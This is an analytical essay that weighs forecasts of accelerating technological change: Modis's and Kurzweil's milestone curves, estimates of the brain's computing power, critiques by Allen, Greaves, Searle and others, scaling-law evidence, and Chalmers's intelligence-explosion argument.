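Theodore Modis collected thirteen lists of milestones from sources such as Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The lists held 302 dates, which he grouped into 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet. He then fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the change per milestone. The logistic curve fitted better, with a confidence level of 70 percent, against 30 percent for the exponential. It peaked around 1990, which would mean that the rate of change in people's lives had just begun to fall when he wrote.

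This is weaker evidence than it sounds. A confidence level of 30 percent means that data that followed the exponential would fit it this badly about three times in ten, so Modis had not ruled out the exponential. By 2006 Modis himself had written that there were too many uncertainties to take the fits seriously. Because the logistic curve is symmetrical and began with the Big Bang, he also inferred that the universe would last about another 15 billion years, but the spacing of 28 events is weak evidence for such a large claim.

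The forecasts are more useful because they have dates. In the 2012 version, Modis expected the next milestones in 2033, 2078 and 2146 if the logistic curve was right. On the exponential curve, they would come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then every few days, and infinitely fast before the end of 2023. In 2002 he had concluded that, on the exponential curve, people still alive in 2026 would have witnessed all the change that could ever take place, which he took as a common-sense argument against it.

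Modis's "exponential" produces a singularity because he plotted change against milestone number instead of calendar year. Each gap between milestones is a little under half as long as the one before, so even an endless series of them adds up to less than 26 years. Plotted against years, his curve is hyperbolic. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, finds a similar absurdity in Kurzweil's claim that twenty years of progress at the year-2000 pace would next take fourteen years, then seven, and so on. Taken literally, that endless series adds up to 28 years. Kurzweil says that his growth stays finite, so the halving must stop at some point, and readers need to know when.

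### Whether new S-curves keep arriving

Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that another takes over when one reaches its limits, and that the successive S-curves add up to an exponential. He counts five such "paradigms" in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the shrinking of transistors on flat chips to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next. He argues that an evolutionary process, unlike a rabbit population that runs out of food, draws on its own growing store of methods and on a varied environment, and uses up neither. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit on computation but places it a couple of centuries away.

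Modis answers that a series of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve. For example, Italy built its railways in three waves and chemists discovered the stable elements in four, and both series eventually levelled off. He also offers an explanation for the double exponential. Kurzweil divides processor performance by price, and when both follow S-curves, the ratio can rise steeply for a time without following any law of its own. Anyone forecasting the ratio should first fit the two curves separately.

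Modis's method has had some success. Using data up to 1988, he projected that AIDS would level off at about 2.3 percent of all deaths in the United States, while other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. The figures up to the mid-1990s followed his curve closely. They later fell as better drugs arrived, and he treats that decline as a separate, downward S-curve.

Other cases have contradicted Modis. One of his best examples was American oil, whose cumulative production had followed an S-curve for decades. Hydraulic fracturing then opened up new deposits, and in 2018 the country's annual output passed its 1970 peak. He also expected the time between new versions of Windows to keep shrinking after Windows XP, which he saw as a sign that the technology was nearing its end. But Microsoft went more than six years between Windows 10 and Windows 11, longer than it had taken to replace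 XP.

His internet forecast failed in a similar way, and American use has since exceeded it by about 20 percentage points. In 2012 he still put the American ceiling at 72 percent and expected the European Union to stay close to its 67 percent. He did allow that a new S-curve might begin after a decade of slow growth. But if a new curve can begin at any time, the old curve's ceiling is little use to anyone planning more than a few years ahead.

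Modis made his boldest claim about limits in 2006, when he concluded that any trend at its knee, the point where growth begins to look explosive, had less than a hundredfold growth left. He had chosen a knee on the curves for world population, American oil and transistors per chip, and found it at between 3 and 28 percent of the ceiling. It was strange to base a limit on the knee, which he had just shown to be subjective, and he had assumed the ceiling for transistors before anybody had seen it. If computing per dollar was near its knee in 2005, as Kurzweil believed, then by Kurzweil's figures it has since exceeded Modis's limit by a factor of more than a hundred.

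In computing, Kurzweil has the stronger case so far, but he lacks a reason why the next S-curve must always arrive on time. Four successions in a century are a good record, but they come from one industry with an enormous market for faster machines. Passenger aircraft also improved through several technologies, from propellers to jets, but airliners today fly no faster than they did in the 1970s. Modis, for his part, can always draw a larger S-curve around the smaller ones, but he can seldom say where its ceiling is until growth has slowed.

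### How Modis's milestones turned out

Modis checked his first forecast twenty years later, in an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The exponential curve had put milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he had seen none. He later raised the number of missing milestones to five. The logistic curve still put a milestone at about 2033, which he suggested might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

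In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) changed his count to 14 milestones in human history since the domestication of fire. The latest is AI, which he rated about as important as the internet. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dates the AI milestone to 2023 and expects the next around 2050, when bioengineering and nanotechnology would arrive with neuroscience and quantum computing. He had once expected a single cluster of advances in 2033. AI came ten years before that date, and he now expects the other part of the cluster seventeen years after it.

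Even if AI counts as a milestone, the exponential curve still fails, because it required one by 2009 and several more soon after. Counting AI is also evidence against Modis's logistic curve. The last three gaps between milestones in his 2026 paper are 46, 46 and 28 years. By his own formula, a shorter gap means more change, so change has sped up since the internet, when he had said it would slow down. In 2002 he placed the peak around 1990, and he now places it at about the time of AI. No gap on the new list is longer than the one before it, so the slowdown appears only in the part of the curve that he has extrapolated.

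The fit is also less convincing than it looks. Modis reports that his curve accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the data, but twenty years earlier he had criticized Kurzweil for treating the same statistic as a sign of quality. He adds checks for bias, which answers part of his old objection, but he doesn't compare his curve with an exponential. The most recent milestones also dominate the result, because by his measure they brought thousands of times as much change as the earliest ones. He calls the milestones an approximate guide, and it would be unwise to treat them as more than that.

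### The chart that points to the present

Kurzweil used Modis's lists for the best-known chart in the debate, "Countdown to Singularity". It plots events in the history of life and technology by how long ago each one happened and how long it was until the next. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

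Part of this pattern is unavoidable. If a list runs up to today, the next event after one a thousand years ago must have come within a thousand years, so every point must lie on or below the diagonal. And on a scale that runs from billions of years down to decades, a gap twice as long as the trend predicts hardly shows. Events at equal intervals would give a flat line, so the slope does reflect something, but the dispute is over whether that is history or the way people choose events for their lists.

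The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil's choice of events was arbitrary. One stage in the evolution of apes might count as an event, for example, while the spread of flowering plants might not. Kurzweil answered such objections by plotting fifteen lists from separate sources, which gave much the same line. This would be a good answer if the lists were independent, but Modis, who had collected them, says they were not. In 2006 he explained that he had drawn up one list and added the dates to another, by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, and that twelve of the others had influenced both. The remaining list was an average of thirteen of the others.

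The twelve remaining lists also have problems. Most cover only part of the period, and one was a biology professor's class assignment. Sagan's is the only list that came with dates for the whole span from the Big Bang to the twentieth century, and he compiled it for a calendar that compresses the history of the universe into one year. As Modis noticed, Sagan seems to have picked an event for each unit of the calendar. The last eleven entries, from the first dynasties of Egypt and Sumer to the present, are all 400 to 500 years apart, which is about one second on the calendar. The most complete list therefore shows no acceleration over the past 4,800 years. This suggests how much a list's format can affect its dates, but it isn't evidence that history moved at a steady pace.

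Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made a different objection in 2006. A chart that measures time backwards from the present will always point to "now", whenever somebody draws it. A historian in 1900 who used the entries up to that date from Modis's 28 milestones, beginning with writing and the wheel, would have found gaps of about 2,470, 1,000, 900, 320 and 120 years, and the next event would have seemed imminent. If the gaps had kept shrinking by the same factor as between the last two, they would have reached zero in about 1978.

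The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that lists of milestones might show acceleration even if history did not speed up, because people remember many recent events and few distant ones. If a compiler keeps roughly the same number of events for each tenfold step into the past, the gaps between events will shrink in proportion to their age, and the points will fall on Kurzweil's line. Modis raised the same doubt about his own data after a woman told him that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on his list. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now will know what Facebook was.

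Kurzweil's chart is therefore very weak evidence for a law, and Modis's S-curve is just as weak because it uses the same lists. But faulty memory can't explain the growth in how many calculations a dollar buys, or why world population multiplied several times over between 1800 and 2000. The case for acceleration in recent centuries is good wherever people have kept counts.

### Patents, innovations and people

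In 2005 the American physicist Jonathan Huebner tried to measure the rate of innovation. He took about 7,200 important innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. By this measure, innovation per person peaked in 1873 and had been falling since. He also found that the number of patents granted in the United States per resident peaked in 1915. If Huebner was right, the acceleration Kurzweil describes had ended by then.

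Dividing by population makes a large difference. If the number of people doubles and the number of innovations rises by half, innovation per person falls even though inventions are arriving faster. Kurzweil's law is about the total number of innovations, while Huebner's ratio is better suited to measuring how much invention a society gets from each of its members. A fall in that ratio would be consistent with ideas getting harder to find.

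Huebner's counts of innovations and patents are also open to the objections that critics make to Kurzweil's chart. The history he used includes only events judged important, and it may leave out recent work whose importance was not yet clear. The number of patents depends on the law and on how companies use it, and a patent for a minor change to a razor counts for as much as one for the transistor. Huebner projected that innovation per person would fall to the level of the Dark Ages by 2024, a forecast that now looks worse than most of Kurzweil's.

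The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev accepts the pattern in the milestones but interprets it differently. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, he divides one by the length of each gap between milestones to get the number of major changes per year. The physicist Alexander Panov had already done this with his own list, and his curve is a mirror image of Kurzweil's chart. Korotayev found that a simple hyperbola describes both sets of events almost perfectly, with a singularity in about 2029 for Kurzweil's list and about 2027 for Panov's. So Kurzweil's chart contains a true mathematical singularity, but it falls sixteen years before his forecast of 2045 and comes from hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil says he doesn't believe in.

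Korotayev thinks 2027 or 2029 is more likely to mark an inflection point, after which the pace of change will slow, than the arrival of infinite progress. His best reason is that world population once followed a similar curve. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that population had followed a hyperbola for centuries and that the formula would reach infinity in late 2026. A simple hyperbola that passes through 3 billion people in 1960 and becomes infinite in 2027 would give almost 29 billion in 2020, when the actual population was below 8 billion. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* notes that population left the curve in the 1960s and predicts that the hyperbolic trend in complexity will end as well.

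The population curve matched the past about as well as a simple formula can, but it failed within a decade of its publication because people began to have fewer children. No one could have foreseen that from the earlier numbers, so a close fit to past data can mislead. We should be cautious about Korotayev's argument too. The slowdown in population growth tells us little about when technological change will slow, and an almost perfect fit to lists of milestones is less impressive if the lists partly reflect what people remember.

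Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, has since distinguished the evolution of the cosmos, which slowed down for a few billion years after the Big Bang, from change on Earth, which has sped up. This counts against the idea that a single law has operated since the beginning of time, an idea Modis called a "bold hypothesis" when he adopted it. It also casts doubt on Kurzweil's longest extrapolations, though computing could still follow its own law.

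### Naming the quantity

Much of this dispute comes from drawing curves for things that nobody can measure. Modis concedes that there is no agreed definition of complexity and plots it in "arbitrary units". Kurzweil predicted about 20,000 years of progress "at today's rate" in the twenty-first century, on the premise that the rate of progress doubles every decade and that the doubling itself speeds up. But nobody can measure a year of progress, so nobody could say in 2026 whether the world had made the roughly 70 years of progress that a steady doubling every decade since 2001 would imply.

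The better questions are what exactly is growing, in what unit, and what limits it. These questions favour neither side. The share of Americans who use the internet can't exceed 100 percent, so it had to level off, and Modis correctly forecast the shape of the curve but got its height wrong. The definition of computing per dollar sets no such ceiling. Its growth is limited by the physics of chips, the cost of factories and the amount customers will pay, which engineers and economists can study separately. A forecaster can also state in advance what would count against an estimate. For example, if computing per dollar took three years to double during the 2030s, Kurzweil's exponential would have failed, regardless of what any list of milestones showed.

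## Whether more computing power brings human-level intelligence

Even if computing per dollar keeps doubling, it measures only calculations. To predict a date for human-level AI from it, Kurzweil has to work out how many calculations a brain performs, when people will be able to afford that many, and where the program will come from. Most of his critics don't challenge the arithmetic but dispute what he says about the program.

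### The brain in calculations per second

Moravec made his first estimate in the early 1970s by comparing the brain's switching operations with those in computer circuits, and got about a trillion operations per second. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that AI researchers' computers then managed about a million, so the figure looked "horribly pessimistic".

He later reasoned from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, whose circuits scientists understand unusually well. Moravec (1998) explains in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives an estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

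*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* also checks this estimate against chess. Deep Blue played at a speed equivalent to 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate, and was about as good as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

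In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second at each connection. The result is 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, the "20 million billion" of Edge's *The Singularity*. For the 2005 book he worked from parts of the brain, as Moravec had. A computer model of the regions that locate and separate sounds needed about 10¹¹ calculations per second, and those regions contain about a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which suggests 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. He chose 10¹⁶ to be conservative.

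These figures depend on what counts as a calculation. They are too low if the molecules inside each neuron do much of the brain's computing, and too high if a simpler method could get the same results. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020. He thought 10¹⁵ calculations per second would more likely than not be enough, and considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible.

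Kurzweil has a good reply to anyone who thinks he underestimates the brain's computing power. In a discussion in 2000, he said that underestimating it a thousandfold would delay the date by only nine years, and a billionfold by 26. With the sixteen-month doubling he now reports, the delays would be about 13 and 40 years. So if computing power keeps growing at that rate, human-level hardware could still arrive this century even if the brain is far more complicated than he thinks.

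### What the hardware did by itself

Kurzweil predicts when computers will match the brain's capacity by extending the curve of falling computer prices. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he notes that it took ninety years to build the first $1,000 computer capable of a million instructions per second, and that by the time he wrote, manufacturers were adding another million every day. A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way's *Ray Kurzweil* (2004) quotes the dates he got from the curve. A thousand dollars would buy the capacity of one human brain in 2023 and that of the whole human race in 2049, and ten years later the human race's capacity would cost one cent. He later moved the first date to 2020.

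Large machines reached Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed, 10¹⁶ calculations per second, about when he expected. Japan's K computer passed it in 2011. Cheap machines are behind his schedule. The figures in his 2024 book imply that $1,000 bought only about 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2023, a hundredth of what he had forecast for 2020, though this matches Moravec's estimate for a brain.

Speed alone has not made computers intelligent. Kurzweil says a 2023 Google Cloud system could perform about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which he estimates is the capacity of 2,600 brains. If hardware were enough, that system should have been able to do the work of 2,600 people.

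The psychologist Steven Pinker had made this objection in 2008, when the magazine IEEE Spectrum asked prominent technologists and scientists about the singularity. He said that processing power was not "a pixie dust" that magically solves every problem. Pinker accepts, in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), that physical computation can produce rational thought. His objection is that somebody still has to find the right computation.

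Gordon Moore, whose observation about the number of transistors on a chip became "Moore's law", was another sceptic in the same issue. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010) reports his argument that a machine would need much more than "just the intellectual capability" to equal a human being, including such things as the skilled use of hands. He doubted that machines would match people in these ways even if they became cleverer than people. His objection weakens the case for a full human equivalent much more than the case for a machine that only has to converse, which is what Kurzweil's bet with Kapor requires.

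Kurzweil never claimed that speed was sufficient, and he acknowledged that his software forecast was the more controversial one. Moravec (1998) came closer to claiming it when he argued, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, that AI systems tend to improve as quickly as researchers get faster machines. In an exchange hosted online by IEET (1998), an institute that studies new technologies, the economist Robin Hanson asked why not dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers, if progress depended on the typical researcher's computer. Moravec held that intelligence also needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge. AI companies have since tried both, by giving fairly small teams enormous computers and much of the text on the internet.

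### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known case against Kurzweil's software forecast in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They thought a singularity might happen one day, but not by 2045. They argued that running existing programs faster would not be enough, and that writing much smarter ones would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition.

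Allen and Greaves doubted that this understanding would come quickly, because of what they called the "complexity brake". According to extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, scientists who look more deeply into a natural system usually need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each step makes the next one harder. They added that breakthroughs in brain science, such as the discovery that the adult brain can rewire itself, come at irregular intervals.

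AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* divides the argument into three possible ways to get the software: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045. AI Impacts objects that they gave no measure of progress for any of them. Even if progress is slow and much work remains, that alone doesn't show whether researchers will succeed by a particular year.

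Copying the brain seems to offer a way around the complexity brake, because copying something does not require understanding it. The neuroscientist David Linden had argued that understanding of the brain grows only linearly. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding*, accepted this but answered that a sufficiently detailed scan, reproduced in a computer, might work anyway. He repeated the point against Allen in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*.

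Allen and Greaves answered this with a comparison to birds, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also highlights. Even with a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, no one could simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together. Experience supports them. Biologists published the wiring of a small worm with 302 neurons in 1986, but decades of work have not produced a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample, and Kurzweil had expected good models of all its regions by about 2025.

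### Kurzweil's reply to Allen

Within days, Kurzweil complained in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011) that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book, which Kurzweil had written specifically to answer criticisms such as the claim that software was "stuck in the mud". *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces much of the rest of his reply.

Allen and Greaves pointed out that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil answered that many scientific laws describe the combined effect of events that are unpredictable one by one. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule, for example, but the gas as a whole behaves very predictably. This comparison makes his law look more reliable than it is. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its trillions upon trillions of molecules. Most advances in computing, however, come from a few companies and laboratories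 that all depend on the same factories and investors.

Kurzweil answered the remark that such laws "work until they don't" with his usual argument that a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limits. That is a fair answer about hardware, where the historical record supports him, but Allen and Greaves were mainly concerned with software.

In discussing software, Kurzweil cited a report by the American president's science advisers. It described a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of about 43,000. This shows that software can improve very fast, at least for one kind of problem, but it's a difficulty for Kurzweil because he bases his dates on the price of hardware. If algorithms can contribute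 43 times as much as processors, hardware prices leave out most of the progress.

Allen and Greaves had also argued that evolution and experience have refined each of the brain's circuits individually. Kurzweil called this impossible, because a brain full of unique circuits would need hundreds of trillions of bytes of design information and the genome holds only tens of millions. He concluded that the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns, including about a billion pattern-recognisers in the cortex. He granted that learning adds a great deal of information but said the same was true of AI. The blog that reproduces the exchange warns against treating the cerebellum, where the repetition is most obvious, as a guide to the rest of the brain.

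Kurzweil repeated that he wanted to learn only enough from the brain to design "biologically inspired" programs, not to copy a whole brain. This makes his forecast more flexible, because a program can be inspired by the brain without being much like it. It also weakens his case for a particular date, because nobody can say how much brain science such a program requires.

### What the genome specifies

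Kurzweil's argument from the genome had already caused a quarrel. The science writer John Horgan reports in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* that Kurzweil had called the brain "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears" because its design fits into a compressed genome of about 50 million bytes. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take two million times as much space as the compressed genome.

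PZ Myers, the biologist who had criticised Kurzweil's chart of milestones, replied in 2010 that the genome specifies proteins and is not a blueprint of the brain. A brain develops as cells containing those proteins interact with one another and their surroundings, so deriving a brain from the genome would mean working out all those interactions. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers* quotes Kurzweil as answering that Myers had relied on faulty press reports and that he himself had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from its genome. Kurzweil expected to learn from brain scans and studies of neurons, and used the genome only to show how much there was to discover about the brain's design.

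Both men had a point, as modern AI illustrates. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a teaching program of about 600 lines, can train a language model with 124 million adjustable numbers. A short design can therefore produce something very large, as Kurzweil argued, because the training data supply the rest. But those 600 lines depend on much larger software libraries, much as a genome depends on a living cell to read it. A short design can also take decades to find, so the size of the genome is little help in predicting when researchers will understand the brain.

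Horgan's own objection was that neuroscientists and geneticists kept discovering more complexity, which had slowed medical progress. Ten years after the first draft of the human genome, doctors had seen few of the promised benefits, and attempts to treat Alzheimer's disease had mostly failed. This was good evidence against Kurzweil's timetable for brain science, but it was evidence against human-level AI only if building such AI required that science.

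### Whether a fast machine could have a mind

Some critics think the project would fail even with unlimited computing and perfect scans. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, a pioneer of connecting brains to machines, says in Genetic Literacy Project's *The brain is not computable* (2013) that "no engineering can reproduce" the brain. The AI entrepreneur Landgrebe and the philosopher Smith argue that machines more powerful than humans are impossible, because human intelligence is a complex system and nobody has the mathematics to model such systems. *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, a forum post, replies that engineers already build ever more powerful AI models without understanding how they work. Landgrebe and Smith's argument may show that nobody can write down an exact model of a person, but a machine doesn't need an exact model to do what a person does.

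John Searle argued that a computer could not understand anything just by running a program, however fast it ran or however well it performed. In his "Chinese room" thought experiment (1980), a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for matching Chinese symbols with other symbols. People outside take his answers for those of a native speaker, yet he understands none of them. Searle held that the same is true of a computer, which also only manipulates symbols by rules. Kurzweil replied that the man is only one component, like a computer's processor, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese, just as a person can understand Chinese although no single neuron does.

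Philosophers still disagree about Searle's argument, but Kurzweil could win his bet with Kapor even if Searle is right, because the judges assess conversation. The argument is a bigger problem for Kurzweil's 2045 forecast. He expects people to do most of their thinking in artificial extensions of their brains by then, and if Searle is right, that part of a person's mind might understand nothing.

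Margaret Boden objected in the essay *Robot Says: Whatever* (2018) that computers have no needs and therefore don't care about anything, while human thought depends on caring about some things more than others. Even if this is true of minds, a chess program can win without caring about winning. Her argument is more relevant to whether people should entrust machines with care and companionship than to how capable machines can become.

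### What large neural networks showed

Engineers produced the software mainly by building it from scratch, an approach that Allen and Greaves had found no more promising than the other two they considered. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. In training, a program repeatedly changes the weights to reduce the network's errors on examples. The design was loosely based on the brain, but the engineers who built today's language models had no map of a brain.

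Kurzweil's account of this history centers on hardware. In 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early one-layer neural network, told him that more layers would overcome its failings, but Rosenblatt died before he could test the idea. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that one-layer networks could not solve certain problems, and most of the funding disappeared. Between then and 2016, the computing power a dollar could buy rose about 2.8 billion-fold, and networks of a hundred layers became practical. Kurzweil considers such networks' ability to solve problems "without understanding them" a key advantage.

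Kurzweil is largely right about computation, which counts against the critics who expected little from it. Allen and Greaves complained that AI programs were brittle, and said that a medical program full of facts about the body could not infer that a tightrope walker must have good balance. Chatbots now make such inferences easily. In 2011, one participant in the online discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* predicted that by the time AI could do this, human-level AI would probably not be far off.

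But Kurzweil was wrong to expect the software to come from brain scans, because AI gained broad abilities while most of the brain remained unmapped. His estimate of the brain's speed was also less useful than it looked, because it covers the computing power needed to run a mind, not to train one. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A brain performing 10¹⁶ calculations per second would need about 60 years to match that, yet GPT-4 was still far worse than a child at many things.

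Progress has been startlingly fast since then, and not only in the length of tasks that METR measures. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The best AI system solved about 5 percent of them when Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of a corrected version in September 2026. Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a revised set of 43, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but the corrections could not plausibly explain the difference.

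ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to everyday learning. A player enters an unfamiliar, game-like environment without instructions and has to discover its rules and goal. People can solve all the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best AI system scored 0.5 percent when the test was released in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September.

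These results show that large networks can do more than repeat what they have read, but they are weaker evidence that more computing power is the cause. AI companies seldom disclose how much computing power they use, and they change their training methods and data at the same time. On the day Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, it also scored 99.9 percent with different software around it, including OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The model was the same, so the extra 37 points came from the software. High scores on either test also don't show that a system can choose a worthwhile problem, remember what it learned last month or repair a tap.

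Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, has changed his mind about how far away human-level AI is. In a 2007 interview with American Scientist, he said he thought human-level machines were possible but very distant. He compared the books of Kurzweil and Moravec to good food blended with dog excrement, because he found it hard to separate their good ideas from the rubbish. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon eclipse humanity.

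Hofstadter was a famous sceptic, but his alarm is not evidence about how AI works, and he went on criticising the quality of what chatbots write. He had long believed that thought depends on loops, in which a mind's activity feeds back on itself, and he couldn't see how anything deep could come from a network that passes signals in only one direction. His theory had led him to expect such networks to fail, so their success alarmed him. But a language model does have a loop of a kind, because it processes each word it has produced before it generates the next, so his theory may need less revision than he feared.

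### Computation, data and method

By Kurzweil's measure, the largest machines matched the brain's computing power in 2011, but human-level intelligence did not appear that year. When hardware will match the brain has therefore turned out to be a poor question. It is more useful to ask which abilities improve with more computation, which with more data, which with better methods, and which with none of these.

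Researchers have partial answers. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, called the loss. When nothing else limited the model, the loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation used in training. Ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The improvement was very regular, but the formula cannot be used to predict which abilities a lower loss will bring.

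The amount of training data can matter as much as a model's size. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same computation as an earlier model four times its size, but on more than four times as much text, and Chinchilla did better on most tests. The training method can matter more than either size or data. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported that when OpenAI trained models on people's ratings of their answers, human judges preferred one with 1.3 billion weights to an ordinary model with 175 billion.

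Some abilities of language models got worse as the models grew. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked models questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The largest models were generally the least truthful because they had learned the misconceptions best, so more computation alone would have made their answers less truthful. Moore's example of skilled hands raises a different problem, a shortage of data. The internet holds trillions of words but very few records of what fingers feel when they tie a knot. A forecaster who wants to know when robots will do housework would therefore learn more from the supply of such data than from the price of computation.

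## Whether intelligent machines would improve themselves explosively

People have so far chosen the data, devised the methods and paid for the computers that make AI systems better. If AI systems took over that work, the past pace of research would be a poor guide to the future pace. I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965. Good's argument does not depend on Kurzweil's law of acceleration or his estimate of the brain's speed, so refuting those two claims does not refute it.

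### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

I. J. Good thought that once a machine surpassed people at designing machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It isn't obvious why a machine that can outdo people could also outdo itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, explains that people built the first such machine. If it designs machines better than they do, it can build one better than any they could build, including itself. Its successor can do the same.

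Chalmers turns this into an argument with three premises. He uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" to mean one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that people will build AI before long, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, so the argument could be sound even if all of Kurzweil's dates were wrong. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI before 2040, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

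Each of Chalmers's premises holds only "absent defeaters". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, took this to mean "unless something gets in the way", and complained in an essay on IEET's site that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper defines all three, and limits defeaters to things that stop a system from using an ability it has, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. If machines turned out to be unable to design better machines, that would refute the argument rather than count as a defeater.

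Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion". Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that computers do the designing. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would be complete in four years. Physical limits would stop this at some point, but the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, also doubts that speed would achieve much. Adapting a remark of Vinge's, he says that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Chalmers agrees that speed is not intelligence. But speed would matter a good deal to machines that could already do research, because they would finish more of it in a year.

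### From human level to beyond it

Most objections to the first premise are the ones Kurzweil's critics raised against human-level AI. Searle's Chinese room does not affect Chalmers's argument, because Chalmers measures intelligence by what a system does. He argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should produce it much faster. He admits that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck or a history too complicated to copy. Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, and the philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), grants human-level AI for the sake of argument. Both object to later steps in the argument.

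The second premise depends on how engineers reach the human level. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if they could easily improve it to get a more intelligent system. Human reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain may not be either, because a more accurate copy would be no more intelligent than the original. But he thought that if machine learning produced human-level AI, researchers would soon reach AI+ by improving the learning algorithm or extending the training.

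Walsh quotes this passage and asks why it should be likely. He thinks it confuses the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at doing it. Deep learning made computers better at recognising speech, but not at improving deep learning. Human researchers had to work hard for each advance in the algorithms. People also learn a new skill far more easily than they learn how to learn, and raw scores on intelligence tests rose only slowly over the last century.

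This argument was a good one about speech recognisers, but it is much weaker against systems that can program. The methods that train an AI system are programs, so a system that writes software can work on them directly. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had found a way to cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. This is a clear case of an AI system improving the process that produces it, though the improvement is far from explosive.

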